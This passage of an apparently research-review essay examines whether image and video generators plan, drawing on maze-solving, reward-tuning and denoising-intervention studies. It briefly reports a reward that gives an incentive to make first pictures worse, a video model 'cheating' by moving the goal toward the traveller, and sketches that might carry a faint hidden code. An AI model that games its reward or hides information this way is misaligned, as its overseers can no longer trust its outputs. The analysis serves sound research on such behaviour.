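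Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-R2*, also trained on series of three edits. They state that an edit's value depends on what later turns will need, but their formula credits each image only with the reward from its own turn. A tester could compare the two methods in the border test by training two copies of one editor on the same series and changing only the credit rule. If borders became common only with shared credit, the credit rule would be enough to explain them.

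In one system, the reward itself creates a reason to do worse at first. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, trained BAGEL, a model that can both read and draw images, to inspect its own picture and revise it up to three times. Apart from a penalty for stopping too early, the reward is

final score + 0.3 × total improvement + 0.3 × improvement beyond the largest single step − 0.5 × total damage.

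A picture that scores a perfect 1 on the first try receives a reward of 1. One that starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 in a single revision receives 1.15, and one that gets there in two equal steps receives 1.225. The reward therefore creates an incentive to make the first picture worse, but training never updates the model on its first picture, and it compares only revisions of the same first picture. First-picture accuracy on GenEval was between 70% and 73% both before and after this training, while final accuracy reached 84%.

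Training covers the revisions, so the model could learn to spread one repair over two steps. The first revision added about 9 percentage points of accuracy, most of the improvement, so the model probably did little holding back, if any. But accuracy counts only pictures that meet the whole prompt, so it could miss a delayed partial repair. Training another copy without the two improvement bonuses would show whether they slow down repairs.

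In *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to make sketches that serve only as steps toward an answer. The model alternates between text and its own sketches while working on a visual question. Training rewards each sketch based on whether the final answer is correct and on a judge's rating of how accurate and useful the sketch is. Scores rose by an average of 5.73 points across seven benchmarks, though some of the gain may come from better text.

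Here reward tuning selects images for their effect on a later step, and training changes both the part of the model that draws the sketches and the part that reads them. This resembles CycleGAN's pair of networks, although the drawing part receives scores instead of gradients from the reading part. The sketches could carry information in visible lines and labels or, less probably, in a faint code. A tester could check which by compressing each sketch as a JPEG before the model reads it and counting how many answers change.

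## Solving a maze in a picture

In CycleGAN, training computed how a trace in the map would help later and stored the result in the network's weights. But when a generator draws a correct route through a maze that wasn't used in training, it must compute at least part of the route while it makes the picture. The first turn is right only if the corridor beyond it leads to the goal. This makes maze-solving the strongest candidate for planning within a single output.

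### Learning routes from solved mazes

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffThinker*, adapted Qwen-Image-Edit, a flow model that edits pictures from written instructions. It receives a picture of a maze and an instruction to join a yellow dot to a blue one with a red line that avoids the walls. They trained it on 30,000 solved mazes, 10,000 at each of three sizes, with the ordinary flow-model objective and no reward. A program then converted each red line into a list of moves and checked it.

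In *GenPlanner*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and Wieczorek (2026) used grids with randomly placed walls. Their network receives separate maps of the walls, the start and the goal, and turns noise into a map of the route. The example routes came from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and training again used no reward. They trained a flow version, a diffusion version and a baseline that predicts the whole route in one pass.

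| Correct routes (%) | 8×8 | 16×16 | 32×32 | 48×48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit before maze training | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DiffThinker | 100 | 97 | 56 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, trained on the same mazes, answering in text | 91 | 57 | 3 | – |
| GenPlanner, one pass | 92.8 | 74.0 | 49.6 | 38.7 |
| GenPlanner, flow | 94.0 | 88.6 | 82.2 | 88.0 |
| GenPlanner, diffusion | 90.4 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

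The two studies used different kinds of maze, so the top three rows can't be compared with the bottom three. In each study, imitating solved examples was enough to train a generator to find routes through large new mazes. With 100,000 training examples, DiffThinker's success rate on the 32×32 mazes rose above 90%.

The gap between one pass and many is harder to interpret. Repeated denoising may give the network time to trace long corridors. But a grid with scattered walls often has several equally short routes, and a network that predicts one map in a single pass may blend them into a broken line, while a generator that starts from noise can settle on one. A tester could separate these explanations by repeating the comparison on mazes with exactly one route.

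Finding such a route may require only a simple procedure. In a maze without loops, the procedure shades every open square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. Only the route is left unshaded. Each round uses only information from neighboring squares, and nothing simulates a traveler. Still, the procedure does work out where the first turn leads, because a corridor near the start ends up shaded if everything beyond it is a dead end. A network that runs 20 times, with many layers in each run, has room for many such rounds.

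This procedure plans the moves of the drawn route, under the definition of planning given at the start. That doesn't imply that a generator plans its own denoising steps, because the moves are parts of the picture and the network can work on all of them at once in every denoising step.

### When the route appears

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied when a route becomes fixed. They gave two video generators, without further training, a picture of an elf on a grid of ice and lakes, and asked for a video of the elf walking to a gift while avoiding the lakes. One generator, Wan2.2-14B, takes 40 denoising steps.

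A half-denoised video looks like noise, but a flow model can estimate the finished one from it in a single pass. If x₀ is the clean video, ε the noise and x_t their blend at time t, a perfect prediction of the direction v = ε − x₀ gives

x_t − t × v = (1 − t)x₀ + tε − t(ε − x₀) = x₀.

Newman and colleagues made this estimate at each step, decoded it into an ordinary video and measured the movement in each square of the grid. They compared the resulting map with the finished video's map using cosine similarity, which is 1 if movement is distributed across the squares in the same proportions and 0 if no square has movement in both videos. At step 5 of 40, the average similarity was 0.93 across 163 four-by-four mazes.

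The 93% is an average similarity, not the share of routes that were identical. If two routes each cover six squares, with equal movement in each, and share five of them, their similarity is 5/6, or 83%. An average of 93% could also come from nine videos in ten matching perfectly and the tenth scoring 30%. Either way, most routes had clearly taken shape by step 5.

Newman and colleagues call this "early plan commitment". The word "plan" may be too strong, because image generators generally settle the overall layout early and the details late, and in a maze video the route is part of the layout. A useful control would be a video whose path solves nothing, such as a fly wandering over a tablecloth. If that path also became fixed by step 5, the timing would not be specific to planning.

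The success rates are better evidence. Videos picked at random solved the maze only 41% of the time on four-by-four grids and 2% of the time on ten-by-ten grids, so the generator often settled early on a route that failed. If it had chosen routes by working out where they led, the routes it settled on early should have succeeded much more often.

Special mazes showed the weakness more clearly. In four of them, the gift was just across a lake square from the elf, so the elf had to take a detour of four or five moves. It did this in only 6% of the videos, and the most common failure was walking straight into the lake. Wan2.2 usually gets routes of that length right when no shortcut is in view.

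On small grids that required an eight-move detour, 29% of the videos succeeded. In 80% of the failures, the gift moved toward the elf. The prompt asked for a video that ends with the elf touching the gift, and a generator trained to produce videos that fit their prompts could do this by moving either one. The gift's movement looks like cheating to reach a goal, and Newman and colleagues call it "cheating" in quotation marks, but it may only reflect that training.

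Newman and colleagues also built a search procedure around the generator. It starts many videos, scores their estimated routes after a few steps, and finishes only the best. This solved 55% of six-by-six grids, while finishing every video and keeping the best solved 44% with the same amount of computing. A short scoring program that the researchers wrote, rather than the generator, compares routes by where they lead.

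### Several faint routes at once

He and colleagues, by contrast, saw several faint lines crossing the maze in DiffThinker's first step. Most of them faded over the following steps. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, describe the same pattern in video generators and compare it to a search that explores many branches and prunes the bad ones. They found such overlapping candidates in 72% of 200 examples they inspected by hand.

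Averaging would produce the same pictures. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy one. If 60% of those images show the upper route and 40% show the lower, the average shows both lines, one at 60% strength and the other at 40%. As the noise decreases, fewer clean images remain possible, and one line grows stronger while the other fades.

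Wang and colleagues reply that these candidates are coherent and suit the task, unlike blur and ghosting, which usually have no clear meaning. This is a good argument against the idea that the faint routes are random artifacts, but not against the averaging account, because an average of sensible routes contains sensible routes. The team found more candidates in a generator trained on reasoning tasks than in ordinary ones. That result is also consistent with averaging, since a generator has to learn which routes are plausible before it can average over them.

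The faint lines show that the network has excluded most of the wrong routes after very little denoising, but not that it evaluates the remaining routes by following each to its end.

### What a reward adds

*Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to solve mazes by producing a series of pictures, one for each move. The model had learned only from images and videos, with no text. One version imitated shortest routes. The other first imitated random walks, so that it would try many different moves, and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

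| Shortest route found, with no illegal move (%) | Imitation of shortest routes | Random walks only | Random walks, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 75.4 | 11.1 | 91.6 |
| Maze | 59.0 | 9.6 | 74.5 |
| Fetching a printer and taking it to a table | 33.8 | 0.5 | 75.8 |
| Average | 56.1 | 7.1 | 80.6 |

This is a large advantage for reward, but it doesn't necessarily show that reinforcement made the model plan. Before training, a program searched each maze and recorded the distance from every square to the goal. A move that reduced the distance earned 1 point, a legal move that didn't earned 0, and an illegal move lost 5. The search program had therefore already worked out the long-term value of each move. Every good move was rewarded immediately, so the model never had to accept a worse picture now to get a better one later.

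At test time the model has no distance map, so it must still judge which way is closer in a new maze. But its whole improvement on this task came from making fewer illegal moves, such as passing through a wall, as one might expect when they carry a 5-point penalty. Xu and colleagues report that the share of failed attempts containing an illegal move fell from 73.7% with imitation to 25.1% with reward. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates shows that attempts with an illegal move fell from 30% of all test mazes to 6%. Attempts that failed only because the moves were legal but not the shortest rose from 11% to 19%.

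The advantage also shrank on grids larger than those in training. The reward-trained model solved 10.0% of seven-by-seven mazes and the imitator solved 9.2%. On the frozen lake, the reward-trained model solved 20.4% and the imitator 9.6%.

The gains could come from a sharpened sampler. The base generator here is the model trained on random walks, which succeeded on the printer task 0.5% of the time. Raising this to 75.8% multiplies the odds of success by about 620, which a tilt can do if a success scores about 6.4β more than a failure. The tilted random walk would then look purposeful at every move, because an optimal early step already reflects the final reward.

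In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a flow-based video generator on solved puzzles, which gave it a 66.1% success rate on mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 72.2%, compared with 69.0% after more training on solved examples. Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of success by only 1.33. It increased the odds more on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining colored dots with lines that don't cross, where success rose from 2.4% to 7.9%, compared with 2.5% after more training on solved examples.

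They also restricted the reinforcement updates to the first 10 of 20 denoising steps, and performance stayed nearly the same, which supports the view that early steps determine the route. The reward measured whether the route was connected and avoided walls. In *Wan-R1* (2026), another system trained on maze videos, the reward instead compares the route with a known solution.

Training on reward can also fail where imitation works. He and colleagues trained the text-answering model Qwen3-VL-32B on mazes, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. Imitation gave the 91%, 57% and 3% in the first table, and reinforcement learning gave 0% at all three sizes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reinforcement run was short and began with a model that solved none of the mazes. Still, the results show that the ability to find a route is poor evidence that a model was trained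 on reward.

DiffThinker and GenPlanner find routes without ever receiving a reward, so their skill can't come from pursuing one. A reward-tuned generator would be about as likely to solve mazes if it were a sharpened sampler as if it pursued reward, so solving them barely changes the odds between the two explanations. A generator might still have acquired the goal of joining the two dots by imitating examples in which someone always joined them. Testing for that goal would require changing what a good route achieves, since solving more mazes of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

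### The lookup table

There is a general argument that no behavior can show planning. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which concerns intelligence in conversation. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent speaker by only looking up replies. Likewise, a table that lists a route for every maze would match the best planner without working out any routes.

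A network could solve small mazes by recalling memorized routes. A four-by-four grid has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns of open and blocked squares, and a table of routes for every pattern, start and goal would fit easily on a phone. Success on grids of this size is therefore weak evidence that a network computes anything about a new maze, unless the tester knows which mazes were in the training data.

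A table of solutions to every possible large maze couldn't fit in the network. A 48×48 grid has 2²³⁰⁴ possible patterns, or about 10⁶⁹³, while the network in DiffThinker has 20 billion weights, which hold 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each. Polowczyk and colleagues trained on 20,000 grids of the largest size and tested on 1,000, so the chance that a random test grid had appeared in training is practically zero. Their generators solved 88% and 89% of the test grids.

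After this reply, Block's argument still shows that behavior doesn't guarantee any particular inner process, because the argument needs only a machine that is logically possible. A tester asks the narrower question of what a file of limited size probably does, and a lookup table for whole mazes has almost no chance of producing these results.

A limited memory could still hold shortcuts that work on most mazes. One is to head toward the goal and step around any wall in the way. This might often succeed on grids with scattered walls, and Polowczyk and colleagues don't compare their generators with such a rule. The video generators whose paths went into the lake seem to have used a similar rule. In a related test, DiffThinker solved all 200 frozen-lake grids of sizes 7 and 8 after training on sizes 3 to 6, 16 and 32. Sizes 7 and 8 lie between sizes it had seen, which is easier than going beyond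 them, as Xu and colleagues' model had to.

Pairs of nearly identical mazes would test for shortcuts better. Both mazes in a pair would have the same two corridors leading from the start, but a single wall far from the start would close the left corridor in one maze and the right corridor in the other. A rule based only on the area near the start gives the same answer for both mazes, so it can be right for at most one.

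If a generator drew the correct first turn in both mazes of nearly every pair, its choice would have to depend on what lies at the far end. By placing walls at many distances, the tester could also measure how far away a wall can be and still affect that choice. Such behavior would be good evidence that the generator works out where a turn leads. But it would be equally good evidence of this in a generator trained only by imitation, so it would not be evidence of a goal of high reward.

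### Disturbing a half-made picture

A tester could also intervene during denoising. Once one route dominates the estimated picture, the tester would draw a wall across that route in both the partial image and the input maze, then let denoising continue. If the finished picture showed another route to the goal, the generator would have achieved the same result by different means, which resembles the definition of goal-directedness.

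But a sharpened sampler should do this too. Suppose the base generator solves a certain maze by the upper route 60% of the time and by the lower route 30%, and gets it wrong the other 10%. The tester then blocks the upper route, and we assume for simplicity that the other two outcomes keep their proportions.

| | Lower route | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base generator after the block | 75% | 25% |
| Tilted by reward, with correct routes scoring 2β more | 96% | 4% |

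The base generator switches to the lower route three times in four, so its odds of drawing a correct route are 3:1. The tilt multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4, raising them to about 22:1. Reaching the same result by a new route therefore can't distinguish a goal from a tilt. If a generator kept drawing through the wall, that would be evidence against both an exact tilt and a goal of solving the maze.

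Existing experiments disturbed the process in less specific ways. Newman and colleagues took the generator's estimate of the finished video at a given step, mixed noise back in and let the generator continue. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25% on their measure, while videos that began with different noise differed by 68%. Even a disturbance after the first step left most of the route in place. The starting noise, which nobody chose for its consequences, therefore seems to determine much of the route.

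Nothing blocked the original route, so even a generator with a goal would have had no reason to leave it, and the result isn't evidence against a goal. The result does affect when the tester should add the wall in the wall test. If the wall is added late, the remaining denoising steps may be able to change only fine detail, and the route could run through the wall for that reason, whether or not the generator had a goal.

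Wang and colleagues tested a much harsher disturbance, replacing the entire partial video with pure noise at one denoising step. The score on a broad set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered the score far less, because the network could restore that frame from its neighbors. The generator was most sensitive around steps 20 to 30. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning takes place across denoising steps rather than from frame to frame.

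The fall in score is weak evidence for planning, though that conclusion is plausible. Pure noise erases everything the generator has made so far, and the later this happens, the fewer steps remain to repair the damage. The same disturbance would presumably also damage a video of waves on a beach, which involves no problem to solve. Testing it on such videos would show how much of the damage is specific to reasoning.

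They also describe cases in which the generator corrected an error, such as first showing the wrong number of cubes and later the right number. Estimates of the finished picture normally improve as noise disappears, so early errors often vanish in ordinary pictures too.

A tester can disturb a model more cleanly if it draws one picture per move. Xu and colleagues replaced each picture their model had drawn with a clean version of the same scene, and success on the frozen lake rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. A tester could instead insert a picture with the traveler in a different square. The model might well recover and still reach the goal, but that would be the expected result of training. The distance map used to compute its reward covered every square of the training mazes, so the model could have learned which neighboring square is closer to the goal, wherever the traveler is.

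### Editing a written plan

Some generators write text before they draw, and a tester can read and change that text. *UniGRPO* describes training the writing and the drawing together, with a single reward for the finished image. The text and the image receive the same credit, so training reinforces whatever wording came before a high-scoring image.

Asked for six cups in two rows, the tuned model described "exactly six identical cups" seen from above and then drew them. The description looks like a plan. But when asked for a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it, the model wrote that the scene was "accurate" and that "no alterations are necessary" before it had drawn anything. *UniGRPO* acknowledges that a good image can follow flawed reasoning.

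The scores also suggest that the text and the picture are loosely connected. When reinforcement learning trained only the drawing, letting the model write first raised a measure of prompt match from 0.811 to 0.821 but lowered GenEval from 0.88 to 0.86. Training the writing and the drawing together gave the best results, 0.838 and 0.90. These comparisons don't change what the text says, so they can't show how much the picture depends on it.

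To find out, a tester could change "six" to "five" in the written description, leave the user's request for six cups alone, and let the model draw. Six cups would show that the drawing stage relied on the original request instead of the written number. If the model drew five, that would show that the drawing stage uses the text, but not that the model had chosen the text for its effect, because every text-to-image generator draws what a text describes.

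A maze makes the edit more informative. The tester would train a model to write its moves, such as "right, right, down", and then draw the route. The tester would then change one move so that the written route runs into a wall. If the drawn line also ran into the wall, the writing stage would have found the route and the drawing stage would only have followed it. If the line went around the wall and reached the goal, the drawing stage must be able to find a route without correct instructions. The tester should also replace some moves with others that reach the goal by a different path. If the line didn't follow those either, the written moves would have no effect on the drawn route.

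A tilt could produce even a text that controls the picture. The tilt weights each text, as it does each partial image, by its factor h, the average of exp(reward/β) over the images that follow it.

Suppose the base model writes a vague description 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time. Vague descriptions lead to a correct picture 50% of the time, and detailed ones 90% of the time. If a wrong picture scores 0 and a correct one scores 2β, the average of exp(score/β) is 4.2 for vague descriptions and 6.8 for detailed ones, so training raises the share of detailed descriptions from 10% to 15%. If a correct picture scores 5β, the share rises to about 17%. The model writes the more useful text more often because training reinforced it, and it doesn't need to predict any picture while writing.
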